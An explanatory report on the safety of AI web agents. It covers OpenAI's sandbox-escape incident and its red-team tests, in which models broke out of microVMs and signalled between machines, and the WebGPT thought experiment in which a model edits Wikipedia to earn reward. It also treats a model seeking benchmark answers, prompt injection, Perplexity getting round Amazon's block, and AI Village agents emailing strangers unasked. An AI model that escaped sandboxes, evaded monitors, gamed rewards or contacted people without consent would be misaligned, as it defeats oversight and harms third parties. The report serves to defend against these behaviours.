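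OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company tested the new barriers by having its strongest models attack them. The models used hundreds of billions of tokens trying to get online, cross internal boundaries and pass messages between tasks meant to be separate. Some escaped from microVMs, which Amazon also uses for its hosted browser, and others signaled between separate machines.

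OpenAI sent fixes to the developers of several widely used tools, including gVisor and the Linux kernel, so other users of those tools should benefit. OpenAI reports that the agents found no easy way to escape without its monitors noticing, but it expects future models to find currently unknown flaws.

### Beam's network design

Reflection, a company that releases models for others to download and run, faced the same engineering problem when it trained its first model, Beam. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks, or about 3.6 million a day. Nobody could read that much activity, so the limits have to work automatically and the records have to be searchable.

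Reflection's design has three main parts. It filters network traffic separately for each sandbox, so one task's permissions need not apply to the next. It supplies software from package mirrors, which are local copies of public collections. It also logs which sandbox is responsible for network activity.

The logs address a weakness in OpenAI's earlier arrangement, in which many research tasks shared one login for the package service. A record of that login alone can't show which agent made a request. When logs identify the agent behind each request, staff can find a misbehaving agent's run and stop it without halting everything else.

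Package mirrors are less reassuring, because OpenAI had them too. Sandboxes that use a mirror don't need to contact public sites, but the software that runs the mirror becomes part of the barrier. If many sandboxes can write to the mirror, agents may also use it to leave messages. A read-only mirror with no internet connection of its own would be much safer, though someone would have to add new packages by another route.

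### Would better sandboxing be enough?

Some critics regard the July incident as an ordinary security failure with ordinary remedies. One critic, Keirstead, asked in The Stack, a technology news site, why OpenAI had made outgoing traffic possible at all. He said that agents should request packages from an outside operator, who would put them in a read-only location. He added that high-security tests commonly use a hardware data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction.

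Keirstead also had the impression that OpenAI had not monitored the environment beyond recording the models' output. The technical report contradicts this, since security tools raised alerts on June 27 and July 5. But it supports his broader complaint, because OpenAI did too little about those alerts.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer and professor at Johns Hopkins University, describes himself as a referee in the dispute. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) criticises OpenAI for failing to act on what its staff saw in May and for a superficial repair in July. The company rebuilt the package service without fixing a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. Better routine security would have removed some of these weaknesses without any progress in AI alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend.

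Green also notes that the problem looks harder because Anthropic and Google have had incidents of their own, and because OpenAI's September failure came after it had strengthened its defences. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, written by a container specialist, concludes from the incident that containers don't reliably isolate what runs inside them, because of flaws in the shared kernel, and that limited network access doesn't stay limited for long.

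Others think the main problem is the models' behaviour. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that OpenAI's report wrongly treats the problem as mostly mundane. He also criticises the report for including almost none of the models' own reasoning, unlike a parallel investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

OpenAI has moved towards this view. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company says it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that could not find a solution rarely gave up, and many looked for one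 elsewhere.

By November, OpenAI was presenting sandboxes in *Managing frontier AI risk* as one layer among several. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported the conclusion that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

Keirstead's one-way arrangement would probably have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, and a hacking test does not seem to have needed anything looser. Isolation is not a general solution, though, because OpenAI's October tests found flaws even in hardened virtual machines, and a model that cannot reach anything outside its sandbox is of little use for most work.

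Better behaviour isn't enough either. Suppose a model attacked its surroundings in one of every 1,000 attempts. A hundredfold improvement would cut that to one in 100,000, but a training run as large as Beam's would still produce about 1,000 attacks.

The two problems also make each other worse. OpenAI found that one of the training runs for the model responsible had sometimes rewarded it for probing its surroundings, and that it probed more as training went on. A model trained in a leaky sandbox can therefore learn to look for leaks. Tighter sandboxes would presumably also improve behaviour, because such attempts would fail more often.

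### What carries over to browsing agents

The incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary browsing agent would try to break out. OpenAI had asked these models to hack software, had switched off the safeguards its customers get, and had let some of them work on a task for far longer than its products allow. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

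The ExploitGym agents had one approved way to reach anything outside their sandbox, a service meant only for installing software, and they got out through it. A browsing agent needs far more access, since it may contact dozens of sites in an hour, often while logged in as its user. Nobody can examine all those sites as closely as OpenAI could have examined its one package service.

OpenAI's strongest remedy, a stored copy of the web, also isn't available to agents that need live sites to do things like book a train or answer an email. It works for research and for much of a model's training.

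The other measures are easier to apply to browsing agents: a separate virtual machine for each session, no shared credentials, logs that identify the agent behind each request, and a tested way to stop the agent. Thirty minutes is quick for a security team investigating a training run, but a browsing agent can send a private file or place an order in seconds. The system has to check actions like these before the request leaves the browser, as CELLMATE does.

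## WebGPT and WebArena: live websites or private copies for training and testing

OpenAI moved the training of its most advanced models to a stored copy of the web in October 2026, almost five years after its own researchers had written about the risks of training on the live web. Developers can train a model to browse on live sites, which strangers visit and edit, or on private copies. They face the same choice when they test a finished agent and when they pay human demonstrators to perform tasks in a browser so that a model can learn from the record.

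### WebGPT's text-only browser

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to answer questions by searching the live web and citing what it found. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, took most of the questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. At each step, software gave the model a written summary containing the question, part of the current page as plain text and its past actions. The model replied with one command from a short list:

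| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Microsoft's Bing search engine |
| Click a link | Opens a link that is already on the page |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next place where some text appears |
| Quote | Saves a passage from the page as a reference |
| Scroll, top, back | Moves around the page or returns to the previous one |
| End | Stops browsing, and either starts the answer or skips it |

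The software ignored any other reply, so the model could not fill in a form, log in to a site or open an address it had made up.

GPT-3 could not use these commands at first, so people demonstrated them. Fifty-six contractors provided 6,209 demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes each, and 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers. The demonstrators worked in a graphical version of the same browser, which gave them almost exactly the same information and actions as the model.

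WebGPT first learned to predict the commands that the demonstrators had issued. A reward model then learned from the comparisons which answers people preferred. OpenAI used the reward model's scores to pick the best of several answers and to train WebGPT further by reinforcement learning. The strongest version imitated the demonstrators and used the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers. Raters preferred its answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time.

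### Why good demonstrations were not enough

Nakano and colleagues asked what might happen if the model could also submit forms. Their example was Wikipedia, which anyone can edit:

1. While trying out actions, the model happens to edit an article so that it supports the answer the model is about to give.
2. It quotes the edited article as a reference.
3. The answer looks well supported, so it gets a high score.
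4. Reinforcement learning makes the actions that led to the high score more likely next time.

The model could learn to do this even if no demonstrator ever had. It starts by imitating the demonstrators, but reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever raises the score. WebGPT's training penalised drifting from the demonstrators' behaviour, which would have made such an edit less rewarding but still possible. The raters probably wouldn't have caught it, because OpenAI asked them to judge whether the references supported an answer, not to research the facts themselves.

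Nakano and colleagues considered the risk from WebGPT very low, mainly because the browser had no command for submitting anything. The browser enforces this limit, so it holds regardless of what the model has learned to do. Opening a link can still occasionally change something, such as a mailing-list subscription.

The WebGPT researchers did not expect the limit to hold forever, because a capable enough system might find a way to give itself more access. They wrote that developers should have to meet a higher burden of proof as models improve, "even at train time". They also suggested tripwire tests, traps that reveal when a model is exploiting its access. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was the kind of escalation the researchers had in mind.

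A read-only browser also does not filter the text the model reads. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to AI agents, notes that WebGPT did not clean the text of web pages and had no defence against instructions hidden in them. A hijacked WebGPT could do little except give a bad answer, because it still had only the same few commands. But an agent meant to book trains and place orders has to learn to use forms, so it needs somewhere to practise where submitting a form does no harm.

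### World of Bits: replaying recorded traffic

Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017), in *World of Bits*, had already tried to build private copies of websites for training agents. They paid crowdworkers to write tasks as questions and to demonstrate the answers on real websites, using a keyboard and mouse. A proxy saved the traffic between the browser and each site. When an agent later practised the task, it received the saved replies, and its requests never reached the site.

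A recording contains replies only to requests that somebody made. If a demonstrator searched for flights from Boston to Denver, an agent that tries Chicago first gets no usable page, though it may have a good reason to try it. Recordings also don't reflect changes the agent makes. If the agent puts two pairs of shoes in a basket where the demonstrator put one, the saved basket page will still show one.

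Even identical searches can fail to match the recording, because many requests include the time or a code for the current session. *Weblica* (2026) describes a system that handles this automatically. An AI agent browses a site while the software records the traffic. The software then replays the session, finds the requests that no longer match, and writes rules for ignoring the parts that changed. Finally, it repeats the session with the network cut off. This makes replay more dependable and lets researchers record many sites cheaply, but it still can't supply a page the agent didn't open during recording.

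### WebArena: working copies of websites

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, built working websites instead. They looked through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories to see what people do online, then set up an online shop, a discussion forum, a copy of GitLab and a system for managing a shop's content. They added a map, a calculator, a notepad and a copy of English Wikipedia. The sites run on open-source software with data from real sites, and a script resets everything after a test.

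WebArena has 812 tasks made from 241 templates. In one, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan an efficient route between them on the map, and write the route into a file on GitLab. A program then checks whether the file contains the route. Other tasks include asking a forum whether people need a car in New York, and deleting a particular person's reviews. On a live forum, every test would post the question again for members to read.

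Zhou and colleagues gave practical reasons for avoiding live sites, not safety ones. Live sites change without notice and present CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to block bots, so two agents tested a month apart don't face the same test. In 2023, the best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of WebArena's tasks, while people completed 78.24%. Those scores are now only of historical interest, but researchers still use WebArena's sites.

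WebArena's weakness is its lack of variety. An agent could become very good at using its one shop and one forum without being able to use a different shop.

### Mind2Web and the moving web

Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) used real websites to get that variety in *Mind2Web*. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to propose tasks on 137 popular sites and then demonstrate them. After checking the results by hand, they kept 2,350 of 2,411 demonstrations. The pages averaged 1,135 elements, compared with 28 in an earlier set of simplified practice pages.

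Agents took the test on saved snapshots of the pages, one step at a time. The best model got 52.0% of steps right on sites it had trained on, but a single wrong step fails a task, and no model completed more than 7.1% of tasks in any of the tests. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent fails at once if it takes a valid route that the demonstrator did not, a weakness the snapshots share with World of Bits.

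Less than two years later, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, went back to 650 of these tasks. They found that 47% were either impossible or had an outdated solution, because the sites had changed. They replaced them with Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and promised to keep replacing tasks as they expired. People judged each attempt:

| Agent | Tasks completed |
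|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

Some developers had reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, an older test with 643 tasks on 15 live sites. Xue and colleagues concluded that WebVoyager was too easy. But their own test, Online-Mind2Web, also covers only a selection of sites, since they left out those with strong bot protection.

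Even so, bot detection has since become a serious problem for the test. *WebHarbor* (2026) reports a November study in which 57 volunteers found that it blocked about 38% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks. When the volunteers compared three agents, only 139 of the 300 tasks gave a valid result for all three, and 128 of those involved only finding information. A live test that loses more than half its tasks mainly measures how agents perform on sites that don't block them, so it loses some of the realism that is supposed to be its advantage over a copy.

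Live tests can also be expensive. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that one run of Online-Mind2Web with GPT-5 in the SeeAct software cost $171 and completed 42.3% of the tasks. A run with Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser Use cost $1,577 and completed 40.0%.

### Do agents learn less from copies?

An agent trained on copies of websites may fail on the real ones. WebHarbor provides the most direct evidence on this. It consists of copies of 153 real websites with 3,518 tasks. About a third of the tasks require logging in, and a similar share change something on the site, such as a booking.

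The volunteers started from a small model that another group had trained further on 704 live websites. They gave the same starting model the same kind of reinforcement learning, but on 123 of their copies:

| Version of the model | WebVoyager (live) | Online-Mind2Web (live) | WebArena (copies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.2% | 47.0% | 26.1% |
| Trained further on live sites | 74.1% | 67.0% | 20.4% |
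| Trained further on copies | 81.2% | 70.4% | 28.8% |

The version trained on copies did better on every test, including those on live sites. The WebVoyager result is the more convincing of the two live results because the volunteers kept all 15 of its sites out of training. The training did include copies of many Online-Mind2Web sites, though not that benchmark's tasks.

The comparison has other weaknesses. It involves one small model, and the group that made the other two versions measured their live-site scores itself, so the sites may have changed between those tests and this one. The versions also practised on different tasks, though that difference is partly an advantage of copies. Nobody could let an untrained model make thousands of real bookings, so a model that practises on live sites gets little experience of logging in or paying. When the researchers turned off WebArena's automatic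 login, the score of the version trained on copies fell the least of the three.

Live sites still offer far more variety. In *Towards Internet Scale Training for Agents*, researchers ran agents on 150,000 sites, about a thousand times as many as WebHarbor has, and the agents completed 16.7% of the tasks. Training on the results was competitive with training on human demonstrations. Agents trained only on the available demonstrations did poorly on a wide range of real sites, and adding the new data more than doubled their performance there.

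Copies also go out of date. *BrowserAgent* (2025) trained its agent on a 2022 copy of Wikipedia. Such a copy works for teaching an agent to search and read, but it can't be used to test whether the agent can find this week's news.

#### Faults in the copies

Coding agents have made websites much cheaper to copy. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) used one to rebuild 149 sites from screenshots, at an average of 83.5 minutes and $3.60 per site, or about $540 in total. Each copy came with tasks and programs that check whether a web agent has completed them.

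Four graduate students checked a sample of tasks on the copied sites and found that 90% were possible, but that the checking program was right only 76% of the time. Most of its errors arose because resetting a site changed its data, and the researchers say that rerunning the programs catches them. Uncaught errors would reward an agent for failing or penalise it for succeeding.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, found a worse problem in 500 artificial sites, where only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible. Adding a stage that finds and repairs faults such as broken links raised the figure to 94.8%. The WebHarbor volunteers relied on human reviewers instead. In a pilot of 26 sites, 13 had visual faults and 14 had broken or shallow functions that the coding agents had often missed. Reviewers then checked each site two or three times, for one to two hours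 each time.

Even working copies tend to be easier than the sites they imitate. Four agents scored between 4.4 and 18.8 percentage points higher on WebHarbor's versions of the WebVoyager sites than on the live ones, though they ranked in the same order. A developer can therefore use copies to choose the better of two agents, but shouldn't expect the same score in real use. The WebHarbor test also leaves the best models little room to improve. GPT-6 Astra completed 86.7% of the tasks according to the checking programs, and 95.4% according to an AI judge.

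### Effects on strangers and hostile pages

Chae and colleagues also argue for copies on safety grounds. An agent practising on live sites may interfere with other users or break a site's rules, and the site's owner has usually not agreed to take part. Reinforcement learning poses more risk than ordinary use because the agent makes so many attempts, most of them clumsy at first. In a training run as large as Beam's, one junk comment in every 10,000 attempts would add up to about 360 a day for other people to remove.

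With a working copy, the developer can cut off internet access entirely. The developer then doesn't need an allowlist, which would leave permitted destinations for an agent to misuse. Resetting a WebHarbor site undoes whatever the agent did there and takes about seven seconds.

But a copy prevents only the immediate damage. In the WebGPT example, a model that practised on a copy of Wikipedia could still learn that editing an article raises its score. The edit would hurt nobody during training, but the model might do the same on the real Wikipedia after release. Developers still have to look for such habits and stop rewarding them. A copy makes this easier, because the site's database records every change the agent made.

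Private copies of websites also keep strangers' prompt injections away from the model, which makes training more secure but gives the agent no practice at resisting them. Developers can add hostile text themselves, as Wang and colleagues did on SOPBench's imitation pages. These planted attacks are safe to repeat and easy to score, but real attackers may try something the developers did not think of.

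### Test answers on the open web

An agent with live access may also find the answers to its own test. WebGPT's questions came from Reddit, where people had already answered them, so OpenAI removed reddit.com and quora.com from the agent's search results. It also hid any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or the reference answer. These filters could catch copied text but not reworded answers, and they must sometimes have hidden useful pages.

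More capable models can deliberately look for answers, as Anthropic found with the Claude model that recognised its benchmark. A filter that matches words is unlikely to stop such a model.

Search engines can make a test too easy even when the agent doesn't cheat. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple agent that only typed a query into Google and opened a result. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, which were supposed to measure how well agents navigate websites, and scored 22% on Online-Mind2Web. In their main tests, Xue and colleagues told the agents not to use Google, but an agent could ignore that instruction.

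An agent working in an offline copy of a website can't look anything up outside that copy. It may still find answers inside the copy if the builders left them there, and its model may have memorized a published test from its training data. Researchers can reduce the risk of memorization by keeping some tasks private.

### Human demonstrators

Human demonstrators cause less trouble for websites than agents in training do. Mind2Web recorded a few thousand tasks, mostly once each, and a person understands what a "Place order" button does. Recording demonstrations poses a greater risk to the demonstrators than to the websites.

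#### Accounts and recordings

A person demonstrating how to change a delivery address has to be logged in to an account that has one. If the account is their own, a mistake could place a real order, and the site might suspend them for behaving like a bot.

Mind2Web's recordings include snapshots of each page, every action, and a file containing all the network traffic, so that other researchers can replay the task. Such a file can contain login cookies and anything the person being recorded typed into a form. Someone who obtained the cookies could use the account until the cookies expired, and a home address would remain in the dataset even after that. Before sharing recordings made in a logged-in browser, researchers would need to remove cookies, form contents and any personal details visible on the page. The page is the hardest part to clean, because a name or an order history can appear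 anywhere on it.

Some newer tools record a person's actions in their everyday browser. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes the Web-Agent Protocol, whose Chrome extension captures what a user does and sends it to a server, which can be on the same computer. The software then turns the recording into a tool for AI agents. This is a convenient way to teach an agent a personal routine, but the browser probably holds the user's logins, and details from the recording could end up in the finished tool.

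WebGPT's demonstrators gave away much less. Their browser had no forms or logins, so a recording consisted mainly of searches, links and quotations.

#### Malicious pages

Demonstrators also open unfamiliar pages as part of their job. Chromium's sandbox protects them from malicious code as it does any other user, but it can't stop them from typing a password into a fake login page. WebGPT's design also helped protect demonstrators. OpenAI's software fetched each page and reduced it to text before showing it, so a page's scripts presumably never ran on the demonstrator's computer.

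If a demonstrator ignores an instruction hidden in a page, as most people would, the recording gives the model a good example. But if a scam fools the demonstrator, the model learns to fall for it too. Deng and colleagues checked every demonstration by hand, mainly for accuracy, and a similar check could catch some of these scams.

If a task needs a live site, an employer can give demonstrators a test account with invented details and a browser in a virtual machine, then delete the virtual machine afterwards. For many tasks, a site like WebArena's is enough. Its accounts and their histories are fictional, so demonstrators can buy things and delete messages without risking anything of their own.

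### What developers do in 2026

Academic groups increasingly train agents on copies of websites and then run a final test on live ones. WebHarbor follows this pattern, and Chae and colleagues also tested their agents on the live sites in Online-Mind2Web. But the rival model in WebHarbor's comparison, also from 2026, was trained on live sites.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also reduced live web access in training or testing for security reasons. But an agent can't practice booking a hotel on stored pages like OpenAI's. It needs a site that responds to its actions, such as a working replica.

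Some live testing remains necessary because no copy reproduces everything an agent will meet. WebHarbor replaces interactive maps and live price displays with simpler versions, and its contributors warn that a high score does not guarantee safe behaviour on real sites. But a final live test can be much smaller than a training run. A few hundred attempts, with test accounts and a person watching, would show most of what the copies had missed. For read-only tasks, developers could also stop the agent from submitting forms, as OpenAI did with WebGPT.

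## Agents on platforms owned by others: Amazon v. Perplexity and AI Village

An agent that shops or sends email for someone has to act on services that other companies own, rather than on a private copy of a website. Sometimes it also contacts people who never agreed to deal with it. In two cases, those affected objected. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over what the Comet browser did in customers' accounts. A month later, agents in a public project called AI Village sent hundreds of emails to strangers.

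### Comet in Amazon customers' accounts

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, gives Amazon's version of Perplexity's first attempt at shopping on Amazon. By November 2024, a Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro" was placing customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon complained that this broke its Prime membership terms and could make returns difficult. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies had settled on terms.

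Comet works in the customer's own account instead. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity, divides it into three parts:

1. The browser runs on the user's computer. It requests pages from Amazon, displays them, and stores the user's password and login cookie.
2. The Assistant, which is the agent, runs inside that browser. It examines the page and sends information about it to Perplexity.
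3. Perplexity's servers run the AI models and send back instructions, which the Assistant carries out in the browser.

Amazon therefore receives requests only from the customer's computer, with the customer's cookie attached. Comet also identified itself as Google Chrome in its user-agent string, the line of text that identifies a browser to a site.

According to Kaba's letter, Amazon noticed the agent in August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the agent. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a new version that got around the block.

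### Amazon's security arguments

Amazon argues that it can't manage the risks from agents it can't recognise. Its terms require agents to identify themselves, but they also confine agents to the public parts of the store, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Comet would therefore have had no permission to enter customers' accounts even if it had identified itself.

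The letter also cites reports that attackers could hijack Comet through prompt injection, which Chaikin and Sahib had demonstrated that August. It adds that Perplexity's terms give the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon bases this part of its case on the terms, and the letter gives no example of Perplexity taking a password. Perplexity told Reuters that credentials stay on users' devices and never reach its servers (Sriram and Nair, 2025).

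Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a former Mozilla engineer who favours user control, takes the injection argument more seriously. Isolating sites from one another could in principle stop attacks that start on other sites, but it would do little about hostile text on Amazon's own pages, such as in a product photo, because an agent has to read those pages to shop. An attacker could use such text to make the agent order goods or write fake reviews.

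According to the same post, this risk probably doesn't explain the lawsuit, since an attacker could do as much harm through an ordinary browser bug, and simple card fraud is already common. The harm may well be as large in either case, but prompt injection has no known complete fix, unlike most browser bugs, which the browser maker can fix with an update.

Comet's false browser name is weaker evidence of deceit than it seems. Chrome's user-agent string includes the names Mozilla and Safari, and Vivaldi and Brave often identify themselves as Chrome because many sites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise. That could explain why Comet originally used Chrome's name, but not why Perplexity worked around a block aimed specifically at its agent.

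Amazon also has commercial reasons to object. An agent can skip the sponsored products that sellers pay Amazon to display, and Amazon is building its own shopping assistants. In its letter, Amazon complains that Comet may not choose the best price and doesn't offer to combine deliveries, but these are drawbacks for customers to weigh and have little to do with security.

### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity mainly argues that its users, not the company, access Amazon. MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban* quotes Perplexity's comparison with Safari, which is that nobody thinks Apple has visited a store when someone shops there using its browser. Perplexity adds that even if its agent did access Amazon, the account holders had authorised it.

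Amazon's lawyer told the appeals court that the shopping stops if you cut the connection to Perplexity's servers, so the user can't be acting alone. The Educated Guesswork post replies that Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs on the user's computer, and Amazon would presumably object just as much. The post also argues against Perplexity that traffic from a user's computer doesn't prove the user directed it, because a vendor could send the browser instructions that have nothing to do with the user's request.

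A customer who asks for a 12-pack of paper towels has authorised that purchase. If an attacker's injected instruction makes the agent buy a tablet for someone else, the order comes from the same computer with the same cookie, but the customer never agreed to it.

### The rulings

| Date in 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
| March 9 | Judge Maxine Chesney, in a federal district court in California, grants Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues |
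| Mid-March | The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, suspends the order before it takes effect |
| August 4 | The Ninth Circuit cancels the injunction and returns the case to the district court |
| September 10 | The Ninth Circuit leaves its August ruling in place |

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against hacking, and on a similar California law. Chesney followed Facebook v. Power Ventures, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had blocked it and told it to stop. Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

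The Ninth Circuit disagreed about who accessed Amazon. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes its reasoning. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person or an organisation, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". In the court's view, the user accessed Amazon because the user's computer contacted it, while Perplexity only received screenshots and sent back instructions. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using agents.

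The court was not persuaded by Amazon's evidence of harm. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court considered the claim that Comet might pick a worse product weak and abstract, and found the cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court as writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

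The court ruled only on Amazon's chances of winning under the two hacking laws, based on the evidence so far. It left open claims based on contracts or other kinds of legal wrong, and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still set terms of service for its users. Eric Goldman, whose law blog published McCarthy's analysis, asks where this leaves those users. The argument that the customer is the one accessing Amazon helped Perplexity, but it might also let Amazon bring claims against the customer.

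#### Why a hosted browser may be riskier in law

The result depended on the traffic's route. Cooley warns that an agent carries more legal risk if its traffic doesn't go through the user's computer, because a company whose own servers contact a site may count as the one accessing it.

That is in tension with the case for stronger isolation. A hosted browser like Amazon's AgentCore Browser isolates an agent better than Comet does, but it contacts websites from the cloud instead of from the user's computer. The court didn't consider hosted browsers, so it may treat them the same way as Comet, but for now a cautious company's lawyers could advise against a hosted browser while its security engineers recommend one.

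#### After the ruling

In August, Amazon asked the court to reconsider. It argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex (2026). This is partly right, because Amazon can scan product listings for hostile text and spot odd patterns across many orders. But recognising a hijacked purchase requires knowing what the customer asked for, which the agent's maker can see and Amazon can't.

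MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the appeals court left its ruling in place in September. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that server evidence contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

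The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta. Amazon said that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse keeps credentials in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. That helps prevent password leaks, but the agent can still misuse an account after logging in.

Amazon blocked Muse without a court order. A site can evidently detect some agents that don't announce themselves, though the experience with Comet suggests a determined maker can soon get past a block.

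### AI Village's thank-you emails

AI Village gives AI agents their own computers and accounts, sets them open-ended goals, and lets the public watch their screens. Its co-creator Adam Binksmith directs Sage, the organisation behind it. Gizmodo reports that an early goal concerned charity and that the organisers have changed the goal several times since.

Around Christmas 2025, the agents' goal was to perform "random acts of kindness". According to the project's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, the agents took this to mean sending hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, thanked Rob Pike for his work on the Go programming language and other software. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reproduces Pike's public reply, in which he said he couldn't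 remember the last time he had been so angry. Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, also complained.

The agent emailed Pike under the name "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", from an address ending in agentvillage.org. It impersonated no one and identified itself, which is Amazon's central demand of agents. Pike was still angry because he had never asked to hear from it.

Isolation didn't help him either. Giving an agent its own computer protects the organisers' files, and they can wipe that computer whenever they like, but the emails stay in other people's inboxes. A single unwanted email is a small nuisance, but the agent can send another with almost no effort, while each recipient has to read it and work out what it is.

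#### What changed

After the complaints, the agents began designing ways to ask for consent and built a prototype of an opt-in platform. A new goal or a new model might undo this change in behavior. An enforced limit, such as a mail server that delivers only to people who have opted in, would be more dependable. Pirch and colleagues similarly proposed restricting which accounts an agent can contact.

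Binksmith accepted that Pike had had "a strong negative experience" but defended the project as a way to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals. AI Village publishes what it learns on its blog, including a November 2025 article on errors, hallucinations and lies by its agents and a February 2026 article on lessons from nine months of running them. However, the November article shows that the organisers had good reason, a month before the emails, to expect that their agents' messages would need checking.

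Willison (2026) returned to the subject in May, after an experiment in which an agent sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its own mistakes and submitted a diagram that the police sent back for revision. He considers it unethical to run experiments that take up strangers' time, and wants the operators to approve any outgoing action that affects other people. People can approve requests carelessly when there are hundreds of them, as Claude Code's users have shown. But an operator who had to read every email would probably send far fewer, which would solve much of the problem.

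### Whose consent matters

The argument from users' choice is much stronger for Comet than for AI Village. A Comet user picks the agent, gives it a task and bears the consequences of most of its mistakes. Amazon also had to spend staff time investigating Comet and building the block, but it already does business with that user and has terms of service and engineers to protect its interests. Pike had no customer relationship with anyone involved, and no user had asked for the email.

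The case for agents that do useful work is similar. Educated Guesswork observes that executives have assistants to handle tedious errands. A cheap agent could handle them for people who can't afford an assistant. It is less clear whom the thank-you emails from AI Village helped.

The best argument for AI Village is that it produces public evidence. Laboratory tests wouldn't show how programmers react to being thanked by a machine. But the organisers mostly wanted to learn about the agents, and they could have done that with volunteers as recipients, much as developers use copies of websites for training.

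Requiring consent for every automated visit would still be a mistake, because a company could use the requirement to prevent studies of itself. EFF's brief cites a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into how Amazon's shopping algorithm ranks products, and warns that the threat of criminal liability would deter people from building useful tools. It seems reasonable to ask for more consent before an agent posts or sends anything than before it reads, because writing to people takes up their attention, while reading public pages at a modest rate uses only a little of the site's computing power.

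### Signed requests

A user-agent string proves nothing, because any program can send any text. A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published one for signing web requests in 2024, called HTTP Message Signatures. A proposal named Web Bot Auth applies it to bots and agents. It works roughly like this:

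1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at an address on its own website.
2. Before sending a request, the operator's software signs selected parts of it with the private key. These include the name of the site it is contacting and the times between which the signature is valid.
3. The request carries the signature and a pointer to the public key.
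4. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. If someone has changed any of the signed parts, or signed with a different key, the check fails.

A valid signature shows that the holder of the operator's private key signed the request. A scammer can't simply claim to be a well-known company's agent, and a site can hold that company responsible for what its agent does. The site can also limit one operator's requests without affecting others.

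The site can't tell from the signature why the agent is making the request, whether the customer approved the purchase, or whether someone has stolen the key. If an injected instruction makes an agent order a tablet, the signature on that order is just as valid as the one on the order for paper towels.

An unsigned request may come from a person, since ordinary browsers don't sign their requests, or from an agent whose developer prefers not to identify it. A shop that refused all unsigned requests would turn away its human customers.

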